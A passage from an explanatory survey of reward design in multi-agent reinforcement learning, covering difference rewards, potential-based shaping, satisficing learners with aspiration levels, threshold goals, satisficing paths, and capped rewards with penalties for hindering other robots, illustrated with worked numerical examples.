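A designer often has a rough idea of a good solution, such as "spread out from the centre", and D has no place for it. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, added such hints by potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), which is higher for more promising states. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra

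γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor applied to future rewards. If γ is 1, an agent gains 10 on entering a state with a potential of 10 and loses 10 on leaving it. Over an episode the steps in between cancel, leaving the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is zero, the agent's behaviour can't change the total, so the hints leave the equilibria as they were. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, stress that the final potential has to be zero for this guarantee to hold in tasks of limited length.

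Devlin and colleagues combined shaping with difference rewards in two ways. DRiP adds shaping based on the designer's hints to the difference reward, D. CaP needs no hints because it gives each agent the team reward, G, plus shaping that uses the value of G without that agent as the potential.

| Method | Reward | Equilibria it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| DRiP | D + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ from the designer | Those under D |
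| CaP | G + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = G without the agent | Those under the team reward |

In a one-step task, D and the team reward have the same equilibria, so the two guarantees are equivalent. Devlin and colleagues point out that D must change the equilibria in some longer tasks. This seems to happen because the term subtracted at each step depends on the other agents' situation, which the agent's earlier actions may have influenced. An agent can then raise its later rewards by leaving the others in situations where they would do badly without it. Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP for designers who need the guarantee and DRiP for those who want the best performance.

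The first test had 100 agents on a beach with five sections, each of which was best with seven visitors. The best arrangement crowds 72 agents onto one section and puts seven on each of the others. With a hint that sent every agent to its place in this arrangement, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than D alone. This is the most favourable case, because the hint practically contains the solution. A hint that favoured slightly overcrowded sections lowered DRiP's final performance, but DRiP still did as well as the team reward with its best hint. CaP beat the plain team reward throughout, and when episodes lasted five steps, it also beat the team reward with the hand-written hint.

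Their second test had four agents that started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points near its corners. The only hint used was to move away from the centre. Without it, the local reward beat D on a grid of 10,000 squares, where agents rarely got in each other's way. Adding the hint to D, which makes it DRiP, almost tripled its performance and put it ahead of the local reward, even when the local reward had the hint too. Some of D's poor result therefore came from a lack of guidance about where to explore.

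The guarantee covers which equilibria exist, but not which one the agents reach. Mannion and colleagues note that an unsuitable potential can lead a team to a worse joint policy than it would have learned without shaping. Combining CaP and DRiP typically did worse than D alone, because both already contain the value of G without the agent, and using it twice only adds noise.

### When G itself is wrong

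All of these methods take G as given, and a designer may get it wrong. Devlin and colleagues recall an experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for every step it stayed balanced, and learned to ride in circles instead of going to its destination. D would not have helped, because with a single agent it is the same reward minus a constant.

The same happens in teams. Suppose each robot at site A causes 4 units of wear that the designer forgot to measure. With two robots at A, the measured G is at its maximum of 7.8, and D makes this split stable. The split's true value is 7.8 − 8 = −0.2, whereas putting all four robots at B would be worth 3.6. No robot can detect the error from its D, because D rises and falls exactly with the measured G.

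Not every error in G gets through, though. Write E(z) for the amount by which the measured G is too high. The error in agent i's difference reward is

E(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − E(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ)

Any part of E that the agent doesn't affect cancels out of D, just as noise from unrelated agents does. If the designer had overlooked a fixed running cost of 4, every robot's D would have stayed the same. The wear at A doesn't cancel because each robot that goes there adds to it.

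A less noisy reward can make an error in G more harmful, because agents that learn faster find the error sooner. Potential-based shaping can't correct the error, because it preserves the equilibria of the wrong objective. CLEAN rewards and exact counterfactual reruns contain the same error, and a reward network trained on the measured G learns to reproduce it. In the example with wear, the designer has to include the wear in G or limit how hard the robots pursue the measured yield.

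## Satisficing as a way of learning

In the example with wear, the designer could protect the system by limiting how hard the robots pursue the measured yield. The economist Herbert Simon studied a limit of this kind in people, who often accept a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, and he called it satisficing.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) gives the example of a house seller who might regard any offer above $15,000 as very satisfactory and anything below as unsatisfactory. This ignores the difference between $16,000 and $25,000, but offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon saw the same shortcut in chess, where a player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position instead of ranking all the moves. In two combinations about eight moves long, Simon needed to explore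 only about a hundred sequences of play for a complete analysis.

The level the seller is waiting for is the aspiration level. Simon (1978) later explained in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that it serves as a rule for when to stop searching. To find the best moment to stop, the seller would have to estimate the cost and likely benefit of further search, which is often too hard. Instead, the seller takes the first offer that reaches the aspiration level. This level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

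The word "satisficing" has since acquired several meanings, which are easy to confuse:

- A stopping rule tells an agent when to stop trying new actions. The agent's reward stays the same.
- A threshold goal changes what the agent wants. All results that reach the threshold are equally good, and all others are equally bad.
- A satisficing reward is a training signal that the designer caps at a set level. An ordinary learner can then maximise it.

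Wynn Stirling's satisficing game theory instead scores the benefits and costs of each option separately. An option is good enough if its benefits outweigh its costs.

### A learner with a moving aspiration level

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) turned Simon's stopping rule into a learning rule for two players with two actions each. A player may switch actions only when its payoff falls short of its aspiration, and the chance of a switch depends on the size of the shortfall. They proved that if aspirations change slowly and are occasionally shifted at random, both players end up cooperating most of the time, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

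Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the rule to any number of agents and actions. Each agent starts with a high aspiration level, α, and a random action. It then repeats these steps:

1. It takes its action and receives a payoff, r.
2. If r is at least α, it keeps the action for the next round. Otherwise it draws a new one at random, with equal chances for all its actions.
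3. It moves its aspiration towards the payoff: α ← λα + (1 − λ)r.

Here λ is the weight on the old value, so a λ close to 1 means slow change. Suppose the aspiration is 5, the payoff is 3 and λ is 0.9. The new aspiration is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. Since 3 is less than 5, the agent also draws again. (It may happen to draw the action it already had.)

The agent doesn't need information about the other agents' actions or payoffs, or even about whether other agents exist. It keeps a single number, its aspiration, rather than a separate estimate for each action as a Q-learner does. This helps in the climbing game, where Q-learners reject the action that could earn 11 because its average payoff is poor. Suppose two satisficing agents start with aspirations of 11 and a λ of 0.99. They always receive the same payoff, so their aspirations stay equal. Until their aspirations fall to 7, only the payoff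 of 11 can satisfy them, and each random draw has a one in nine chance of producing it. The fall takes about 28 rounds, which gives the pair roughly a 96% chance of finding the 11. They then keep choosing that action, because one good result is enough and the earlier losses of 30 don't count against it.

This depends on a joint action giving the same reward every time. If the best joint action gave a reward of 10 or 12 at random, an agent with an aspiration of 11 would abandon it the first time it received 10.

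### The many-player social dilemma

Stimpson and Goodrich tested the rule on a game in which each of N agents has M units of effort to divide between a group goal and a selfish one. A unit given to the group goal is worth 1/(NM) to every agent, or 1/M in total. A unit kept for the selfish goal is worth k/M to that agent alone. If k lies between 1/N and 1, keeping a unit is better for the agent and giving it is better for the group. After rescaling, an agent that gives uᵢ units while the others give u₋ᵢ in total receives

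Rᵢ = [(1 − kN)uᵢ + u₋ᵢ] ÷ [NM(1 − k)]

Everyone receives 1 if all give everything and 0 if nobody gives anything. A companion paper, Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, illustrates the game with three agents, two units each and a k of 0.5:

| Units the agent gives | Its reward if the others give everything | Its reward if the others give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
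| 1 | 1.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.33 |

Each agent always does best by giving nothing, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. A difference reward would remove the dilemma, since each unit given raises the agents' total. Stimpson and Goodrich changed only how the agents learn, not the rewards.

Q-learners usually ended up at the equilibrium. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) reports that their rate of cooperation was 40% with two agents, 35% with three and 20% with ten. Pairs of satisficing agents usually cooperated fully or nearly fully. Their average reward fell only slowly as the number of units grew to 20, mainly because they sometimes settled just short of full cooperation.

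Larger groups did much worse. With ten agents and a moderate number of units, the average reward approached 0.5, which is what random choice would earn. All the agents have to draw a good action at about the same time, and with four options each, all ten give everything in only about one draw in a million.

### Why aspirations should start high

When two agents have ten units each and k is 0.6, their rewards add up to a tenth of the units they give, so the total is at most 2, which requires both to give everything. While both aspirations are above 1, no joint action can satisfy both agents. One agent can be satisfied by giving little when the other gives a lot, but the other is then dissatisfied and keeps changing its action, so this soon ends. When both aspirations reach 1, full cooperation is the only joint action that satisfies both agents.

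If the agents started with aspirations of 0, they would accept any joint action in which each of them received a reward of at least 0, including giving nothing at all.

High aspirations help only if they fall slowly enough for the agents to come across the right joint action in time. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, turned this into a general guarantee. A joint action is Pareto efficient if no other joint action gives every agent more, and nearly efficient if none gives every agent more than a small extra amount, ε. If h and l are the highest and lowest possible payoffs, an aspiration can move by at most (1 − λ)(h − l) per round. The aspirations therefore need at least

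ε ÷ [(1 − λ)(h − l)]

rounds to fall through a band of width ε below the efficient payoffs. During that time, only nearly efficient joint actions can satisfy everyone. If n agents are drawing from m actions each, they hit on any particular joint action with a probability of 1/mⁿ per round. The chance of finding an efficient one in time can thus be made as high as the designer likes by moving λ closer to 1, provided that no agent gets stuck on an action that rules it out.

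For example, Crandall and Goodrich used a game with two agents, three actions each and payoffs from −5 to 3. With an ε of 0.5, a 99% guarantee requires about 40 rounds in the band, so λ must be at least 0.9984. Five such agents would need about 1,100 rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the agents often learn successfully with a lower λ.

The rule also did well in other games. In the stag hunt, both agents receive 100 if they cooperate and 50 if neither does, but an agent that cooperates alone loses 125. Agents using Q-learning and two other standard methods ended up with 50, while the satisficing agents reached 100. In 50 random two-agent games, the satisficing agents had all settled within about 100 rounds, while agents using the other methods were still changing after 15,000.

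### Exploitation by selfish agents

An agent that can learn to cooperate might also be easy to exploit. Suppose the other agents in the social dilemma never give anything. The satisficing agent then receives 0 for giving nothing and less than 0 for giving anything, so its aspiration falls below 0. For a while, giving nothing is the only action that satisfies it. If its aspiration falls further before it draws that action, it may settle on giving a unit to agents that give nothing back.

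Stimpson and Goodrich proved that this is unlikely when aspirations change slowly. With ten units and a λ of 0.99, their bound guarantees only about a 60% chance that the agent learns to give nothing. Raising λ to 0.999 increases the guaranteed chance to more than 99.99%, but learning takes about ten times as long.

The proof covers opponents that are always selfish. Crandall and Goodrich (2008) found that a cleverer opponent can do more damage by "pumping" the agent's aspiration. They give an example in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The satisficing agent's payoffs are:

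| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | −9 | 4 |
| Agent plays B | 3 | 2 |
| Agent plays C | 1.8 | 1 |

Action B guarantees the agent at least 2. Once the agent has settled on B, the opponent can play a for a while, which gives the agent 3 and raises its aspiration. When the opponent goes back to b, the payoff of 2 no longer satisfies the agent. The agent starts choosing actions at random again, and the opponent can inflict a loss of 9 when it chooses A. After enough of these cycles, the aspiration may drop below 1.8 and the agent may settle on C, which can yield as little as 1. WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning, learned to exploit the agent in this game when λ was 0.99, but not when λ was 0.999.

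Crandall and Goodrich call a learner secure if its long-run average payoff is almost as high as the payoff it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. The original rule is not secure in this sense, but their modified version, SALT, is. SALT occasionally resets its aspiration to a new level and records its average payoff after each reset. One of the levels it can choose is its guaranteed payoff, and after choosing that level it plays its safest action until the next reset. An agent that is losing by trying other levels therefore learns to play safe. The guarantee is modest, since some methods protect an agent better by randomising. SALT lost slightly on average against two of these in games of pure conflict.

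### Settling for a poor joint plan

The main objection to satisficing is that agents may be satisfied too early. Starting with high aspirations doesn't always prevent this, as another of Crandall and Goodrich's games shows. The row agent's payoff comes first:

| | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| Row agent plays B | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

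The best plan for the pair is B and b, which gives the row agent 100 and the column agent 75. If both aspirations start at 100, the column agent won't accept this plan until its aspiration has fallen to 75. By then the row agent's aspiration has usually fallen to 88, and A satisfies it whatever the column agent does. The row agent then stays with A, the column agent can get no more than 50, and both end up with less than they could have had.

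In 2004, Crandall and Goodrich responded by letting a settled agent's aspiration occasionally jump to just above the highest payoff it has seen, which restarts the search. In a social dilemma with two agents and four actions, these agents settled on full cooperation 86.6% of the time, on similar efficient outcomes 8.4% of the time and on inefficient ones 5% of the time. SALT also learns what value the aspiration should jump to. In the game above, the row agent learned to reset its aspiration to about 100 and the column agent to about 75, and they reached B and b.

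Suitable starting aspirations exist for every two-agent game, and they were missing in only 2.62% of random games with three agents, two actions each and two payoff levels, but they are hard to find. SALT finds them, but this slows learning. In the social dilemma, its results still fell sharply as the number of agents grew unless it learned more slowly.

More seriously, a Pareto efficient outcome can have a low G. Four robots crowded at site A are in a Pareto efficient arrangement, because any other arrangement leaves at least one robot slightly worse off at site B.

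Satisficing robots wouldn't settle there if their aspirations started high and fell slowly. The aspirations would sink to about 1.5 and stay near that level. A robot at B would never be satisfied, so it would keep trying A until all four were there, and then all four would draw again. G would average about 6.2, which is much better than the 4 that Q-learners get but worse than the 6.8 that robots would average by flipping coins. The rule can only settle on one fixed joint action, and the robots would have to take turns for all of them to do well. Crandall and Goodrich saw the same weakness in Shapley's game, where satisficing agents never settled and averaged 33, while agents that took turns would have averaged 50.

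### Goals with a threshold

A threshold can also be part of the goal. In *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi (2023) study agents that only want to reach a set total reward. They calculate the equilibria of games between such agents instead of having the agents learn. They argue for thresholds because maximising agents will abandon a good joint plan for a tiny gain.

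In their example, with numbers added, the first agent can either take a reward of 1 immediately, which ends the game, or hand control to the second agent. The second agent earns 1 in every round it keeps control, and it can end the game at any time by giving the first agent 100. Rewards lose half their value each round.

If the second agent keeps control for three rounds, it earns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875. If it then ends the game, the first agent receives 100/16 = 6.25. But a second agent that maximises never gives up control, because each extra round adds to its earnings, which would total 1 if it kept control forever. The first agent therefore does best to take its reward of 1 at the start, which leaves the second with nothing. If the second agent instead aims to earn at least 0.875 and the first aims to earn at least 5, three rounds of control meet both goals, and neither agent has a reason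 to deviate.

Thresholds remove the reason to leave a good plan without giving agents a reason to adopt it. The second agent would also meet its goal by keeping control forever. The four robots have the same problem. If each only wants at least 0.9, the best split is an equilibrium, because the robots at B no longer gain anything by moving to A. But every other arrangement is an equilibrium too, including all four at B, where G is only 3.6.

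A single threshold also discards a lot of information, since narrowly missing it counts the same as earning nothing. Rajasekaran and colleagues allow several thresholds per agent, and each agent tries to reach as many as it can. This lets an agent prefer clearly better results while ignoring tiny gains. If the thresholds are close enough together, an equilibrium of the game with thresholds corresponds to an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which no agent can gain more than a small fixed amount by deviating. It is an open question whether the reverse holds.

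### Satisficing paths

Game theorists also use "satisficing" for agents that are satisfied only when they are doing as well as possible against the others' current behaviour. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) defines a satisficing path as a sequence of joint strategies in which any agent that is already playing a best reply keeps its strategy. The other agents may change theirs in any way, even for the worse. If such a path leads from every starting point to an equilibrium, agents that keep their strategies when satisfied and experiment otherwise at least have a way to reach one.

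They proved that such paths exist in two-player games, with a small tolerance for what counts as a best reply, and in symmetric games with any number of players. For symmetric games, they also gave a learning algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) extended the existence result to all one-step games with finitely many players and actions.

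In their proof, more agents become dissatisfied before everyone is satisfied. For example, in matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances. Suppose both show heads. The first player is winning and has to stay put. If the second switches to tails, it wins and has to stay put in turn, and the players can cycle like this forever. If the second player instead shows tails 70% of the time, it isn't playing its best reply, since it would win more often by always showing tails. Heads is no longer the first player's best reply either. Both players are now dissatisfied and free to change, so they can move directly to the equilibrium.

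The result relies on players being able to randomise. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) gives a three-player game with a single equilibrium in fixed actions. If exactly two players are satisfied at the start, no satisficing path in fixed actions reaches the equilibrium.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction Paths in Markov Games*, settled the question for Markov games, in which the agents' actions also move the environment from one state to another. Such games are often used to model multi-step learning tasks. They proved that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, a satisficing path of finite length leads from any starting point to an equilibrium. The proof treats each combination of a player and a state as a separate virtual player and groups together those that belong to the same real player. A group has to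 keep its current strategies only if every member is playing a best reply. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the path or an estimate of how long a random search would take.

The equilibrium at the end of a satisficing path may also be a bad one. Under the local reward, the four robots' only equilibrium is the crowd at site A, so any satisficing path that reaches an equilibrium ends there, even if it starts from the best split.

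## Satisficing rewards that penalise hindering others

Satisficing paths still leave the four robots crowded at site A, because the local reward stays the same. A satisficing reward replaces it with one that caps the agent's own yield and penalises the agent for hindering the others by more than a tolerated amount.

Satisficing rewards that penalise hindering others have no agreed formula. Researchers have combined caps and penalties in several ways, usually under other names. The version below is an illustration simple enough to check by hand.

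### A cap, a tolerance and a penalty

Let yᵢ be agent i's own yield and hᵢ the total yield that the others lose because agent i is there, which is the harm that a difference reward (D) subtracts in full. The designer chooses a cap c, a tolerance t and a penalty p. The reward is

Sᵢ(z) = min(yᵢ(z), c) − p, if hᵢ(z) > t

Sᵢ(z) = min(yᵢ(z), c), otherwise

With a cap of 0.9 and no penalty, every split of the four robots is an equilibrium, as it was when each robot only had to reach a threshold of 0.9.

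The penalty gives the robots a reason to prefer some splits to others. Each robot at A lowers the yield of every other robot there by 1, so the others lose 1, 2 or 3 in total when two, three or four robots are there. The table shows the rewards at A with a cap of 2 and a penalty of 2. A robot at B harms nobody and always receives 0.9.

| Robots at A | Own yield at A | Harm to the others | Reward, tolerance 0.5 | Reward, tolerance 1.5 | Reward, tolerance 2.5 |
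|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With a tolerance of 1.5, two robots at A receive 2 each. A third would receive 0 there, so it stays at B, and the robots settle at the best split, where G is 7.8. A tolerance of 2.5 lets the third robot join A without a penalty, and G falls to 6.9. A tolerance of 0.5 leaves only one robot at A, and G is 6.7. The reward's alignment is 1 with a tolerance of 1.5 but 0.625 with the other two, not much better than the local reward's 0.5.

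Any tolerance from 1 to just under 2 would work, but to find that range the designer has to know how much harm the robots do at the best split, which is close to knowing the split itself. The penalty also has to be larger than 1.1, because a third robot at A would lose that much by going back to B and would otherwise stay.

Good settings can also go out of date. Suppose site B improves and now yields 2.5 per robot. The best split puts one robot at A, for a G of 11.5, and D leads the robots there without any adjustment. The satisficing reward caps the 2.5 at 2, the same reward a robot receives at A when no more than two are there. Splits with zero, one or two robots at A are now all equilibria, and G is 10, 11.5 and 11 respectively.

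In the original example, the same tolerance and penalty would produce the best split even without the cap. The cap is useful because it limits what an agent can gain by causing harm. Without it, a robot that could obtain 50 by ruining everyone else's work would accept the penalty of 2 and keep 48. With the cap, the robot would receive 0, which is less than it gets at B. The designer can therefore set a large enough penalty without knowing the largest possible gain. A cap also removes the incentive to pursue tiny improvements, which is why Rajasekaran and colleagues favour thresholds.

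Caps and penalties deliberately change which action is best for an agent, unlike potential-based shaping. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used such shaping to give a Q-learner hints based on a cooperative strategy. In their game, mutual cooperation earns 3 per round and mutual defection earns 1. Between two plain Q-learners, a quarter of the runs averaged about 1.5 or less. With the hints, a quarter averaged 2.25 or less. But against an opponent that always cooperated, the learner with hints still defected and earned nearly 4, because defecting was its best action.

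### Caps on their own

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, discuss agents that gather resources and should leave what they don't need for others. They point out that making the reward rise more slowly isn't enough, because the agent still gains by collecting more. They suggest a reward that falls once the agent passes its target:

u = −|ω − total reward collected|

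where ω is the target. An agent with a target of 5 receives −2 whether it collects 3 or 7.

This formula penalises an agent for exceeding the target, whether or not it harms others. In the four-robot example, no target makes the best split stable. The two robots at A get 3 each and would stay only if the target were at least 1.95, because below that the 0.9 at B would be closer to it. The two at B would stay only if the target were at most 1.45, because above that the 2 they could get at A would be closer.

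Capping a total also makes learning harder. An agent that has collected enough should act differently from one that hasn't, even in identical surroundings. Vamplew and colleagues note that a Q-learner may therefore need a record of its past rewards. The designer must also decide whether the cap applies to each episode or to the long-run average. For example, an agent that obtains 0 and 4 in alternate episodes averages 2, which reaches a cap of 2 on the average. If the cap of 2 applies to each episode instead, the 4 counts as 2 and the average is only 1.

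*Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives each agent a record of this kind. The total an agent has collected over the last few steps determines its reward for the next item. In one version, the reward shrinks exponentially as the total grows. In another, the reward is a step function, so the agent receives the full reward up to a threshold and nothing above it. These two versions only limit the reward. A third gives −1 above the threshold, which penalises the agent for collecting too much, whether or not it hinders others.

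Sun and colleagues tested the rewards in two games, one about gathering apples and the other about hunting prey. In both, a fast agent moves two squares at a time and a slow one moves one. Diminishing rewards significantly increased what the slow agent obtained. They recommend the step function because it worked with the widest range of thresholds. When apples were scarce, the cap made little difference, since it affects only an agent that has recently collected enough.

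Once satisfied, the fast agent probably has a small reason to hold back, unlike the robots with a cap of 0.9, which might go anywhere. Surplus apples count towards its recent total, so taking one for no reward can delay the next apple that does earn something.

They measured equality by entropy, which for two agents is 1 when they share equally and about 0.72 when one takes 80%. They also tracked the total collected, which tended to be lower with diminishing rewards because new apples appear only after an agent takes the old ones. If G is the total, this cap lowers G somewhat but makes the division more equal.

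### Robots that block a corridor

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018) is the closest working example of a cap combined with a penalty. It trains robots on a grid to reach their own goals without colliding. A robot loses 0.3 for each move, 0.5 for each step it waits away from its goal, and nothing while it is on its goal, so its reward levels off there. In dense maps, robots trained on an earlier, fully selfish version of the reward went to their goals as fast as possible and stayed there, blocking other robots even though letting them through would have ended the episode sooner and increased everyone's reward.

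Sartoretti and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for a robot that stays on its goal while preventing another robot from reaching its own goal or delaying it by ten or more steps. They detect blocking by calculating each robot's shortest path with all the robots in place, and again with each of the other robots removed in turn. Leaving the goal, waiting for one step and returning incurs a total penalty of 1.1, which is less than the penalty for staying and blocking.

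Robots trained without the penalty learned a worse policy. Training also went worse without demonstrations from a central planner, or without extra practice on small, crowded maps. Giving joint rewards to robots near each other made no noticeable difference. The full method handled up to 1,024 robots on a large open map with almost perfect success, but it struggled with more than eight robots on a small map full of obstacles.

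The tolerance of ten steps matches the width of the area a robot can see. It applies to each delayed robot separately, so a robot can delay any number of others by nine steps each without a penalty. *SCRIMP* (2023) similarly penalises a robot only when it lengthens another's path by more than ten steps. In *ALPHA*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) multiply the penalty by the number of robots blocked.

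### Rewards that depend on the neighbours

An agent doesn't have to calculate the harm it causes if the others report how they are doing. Chapelle, Simonin and Ferber (2002), in *How Situated Agents can Learn to Cooperate by Monitoring their Neighbors' Satisfaction*, simulated robots that clear large plates from a walled area. "Pushers" move plates to a base, and "cutters" divide them into smaller ones. Each robot broadcasts a satisfaction score that rises as its task progresses, falls when the task goes backwards and falls fastest when the robot is stuck.

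When a robot tries out a behaviour, its reward depends on its neighbours' scores. If their signals conflict, the most dissatisfied neighbour takes priority. With scores between −1 and 1, let s₀ be the first score the robot receives during the trial and s̄ the average. The reward, before a final rescaling, is

Δ = (s̄ − s₀)/2

r = |Δ| × Δ + (1 − |Δ|) × s̄

If a neighbour starts at −1 and averages 0 during the trial, Δ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.25. If the neighbour stays at 0 throughout, the reward is 0. The robot thus gets more credit when its neighbour's situation improves.

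Cutters learned to hold a plate steady while another cutter worked on it, which speeds up the cut. A cutter that was holding a plate near a dissatisfied pusher learned to help push, even though the weight for this behaviour started at zero. Both types of robot learned to run away from dissatisfied pushers less often, since leaving doesn't help move a heavy plate.

This design neither caps the robot's own yield nor includes a tolerance. It uses neighbours' scores to penalise hindrance, because dissatisfied neighbours have low scores, and to reward help. Chapelle and colleagues described which behaviours emerged but wrote that the evaluation of their model was still pending, so how much the design benefits the whole system is unknown.

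A neighbour's score may also fall because of the neighbour's own mistake. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, avoid this by using the best reward that the neighbour could still obtain:

reward = (1 − α) × own reward + α × average of the neighbours' best possible rewards

where α is between 0 and 1. In their example, a robot gets closer to its goal by going either up or right, and its own reward is −0.070 in both cases. If it goes right, its neighbour can also move closer to its goal, for −0.070. If it goes up, the neighbour's best remaining option is worth −0.075. With α at one half, the robot receives −0.070 for going right and −0.0725 for going up, whatever the neighbour then does. There is no cap or tolerance here either, because any reduction in a neighbour's prospects lowers the reward.

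Song and colleagues added this reward to DHC, an existing path-finding method, and settled on an α of 0.1675. The success rate rose by more than 20% in the most crowded tests. On a map of 1,600 squares, the average number of steps fell by 16% with 64 robots, from 180 to 151, but by 21% with only four robots, which would seldom meet, so some of the improvement probably has little to do with cooperation. Song and colleagues also slightly increased the reward for moving towards the goal and fine-tuned their network several times while adjusting α.

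Using prospects removes the noise caused by the neighbours' choices, but also the information about where they are. In the four-robot example, the other three can obtain at most 6.9 in total if a robot goes to B and 4.9 if it goes to A. The robot's penalty for going to A is the same whether the site is empty or full. With α at one half, three robots end up at A. The best split requires α between about 0.62 and 0.76, so this reward needs calibrating too.

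### Agents that fine each other

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the agents impose the penalties themselves. Each agent first trains a neural network to predict which action by another agent would hurt it most. An action counts as harmful if the network gives it more than an even share of the probability, which is one fifth when there are five actions. The penalty increases with this probability, and the agent that imposes it also loses some reward. This design penalises harm above a threshold but has no cap.

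Tang and colleagues calculated how large the fine should be in a game with five agents, each of which can keep one unit or contribute it. The game triples the contributions and divides them equally. An agent that contributes its unit gets 0.6 back from it, and so loses 0.4. If the other four agents all fine an agent that keeps its unit, fines above 0.1 each should make contributing worthwhile.

In the experiments, agents needed fines larger than the calculated minimum. A fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when imposing it cost no more than 0.4, while fines of 0.3 or more worked at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Agents that have to learn the consequences of their actions may need fines clearly above the minimum.

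The method also outperformed the alternatives in four grid games. In one, the coin game, an agent gains 1 by taking any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Tang and colleagues set the fines separately for each game, between 0.4 and 2.1, to offset what an agent could gain by defecting. When they replaced the trained network with a random one, the collective reward in the coin game fell from 24.6 to 0.01, so fines evidently help little if they fall on the wrong actions.

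### Who is to blame when two agents collide

In *PRIMAL2* (2020), two robots that try to enter the same empty square each receive a penalty of 2. Removing either robot would prevent the collision, so comparing outcomes with and without each robot makes each fully responsible. The penalty discourages collisions but doesn't determine which robot should go first.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the square alone, 0 for waiting, and −2 for a collision. If the other robot enters with probability q, the average reward for entering is 1 − 3q. Two robots with the same policy are in equilibrium when each enters a third of the time. They then collide in one attempt out of nine and both wait in four out of nine.

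A right-of-way rule can break the tie. In a task where robots fetch food pellets, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) gives a robot a penalty of 2 for a collision only if it isn't carrying anything. An empty robot then has a reason to let a loaded one pass. The tie remains between two empty robots, though, and two loaded robots receive no penalty when they collide.

*Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which robots choose their roles as they go. Robots that run copies of the same network tend to act alike at a bottleneck, so none gives way. Each robot therefore identifies the other robot that affects it most and chooses how much weight to give that robot's reward, on a range from selfish to altruistic. Nearby robots can see this choice. One robot can then go ahead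 while the other waits. The method outperformed other learning-based planners on random, room-like and maze-like maps.

The test in *PRIMAL* can also miss a blockage when more than one robot causes it. Suppose two robots are parked one behind the other in a corridor one square wide. Removing either still leaves the corridor blocked, so neither counts as blocking. Removing both would reveal the harm, as removing whole trios did in the bar problem, but a large team has too many possible groups to check. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) makes the penalty for side effects depend on the joint action of all the agents, while each agent's task reward depends only on what that agent does. A joint penalty can cover the two parked robots, but it still has to be divided between them.

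### Avoiding penalties by doing nothing

An agent can usually avoid penalties for hindrance by keeping out of the way, and large penalties make this more attractive. In the best split of the four robots, with a tolerance of 1.5, if a third robot strays into A, all three robots there are penalised, including the two that belong there. Suppose each robot at B strays one time in twenty. With a penalty of 2, a robot at A still receives an average reward of about 1.8. With a penalty of 12, the average falls to about 0.83, and the robots at A would do better to leave. A cap makes this problem worse because it limits the reward an agent can get to offset an occasional penalty.

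One remedy is to penalise inactivity. Sartoretti and colleagues penalised agents more for waiting away from the goal than for moving, and training converged poorly when they made the two penalties equal. A larger penalty for waiting isn't always necessary, since He and colleagues used 0.3 for both in *ALPHA*.

Another approach is to penalise undesirable behaviour only when the team succeeds. *s3* (2026) trains teams of language models to solve problems and gives a team a reward of 1 for success, minus up to 0.25 depending on how much of its text allowance it uses. A team that succeeds using half of its allowance receives 0.875, and a team that fails receives 0 however much it writes. If the penalty also applied to failures, a team that used its whole allowance and failed would receive −0.25, so a struggling team would do better to give up at once.

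This approach suits cases where an agent's actions harm its own team. If a robot blocks a corridor and then fails at its own task, it has still delayed the others, so the penalty should still apply.

### Harm that serves the team

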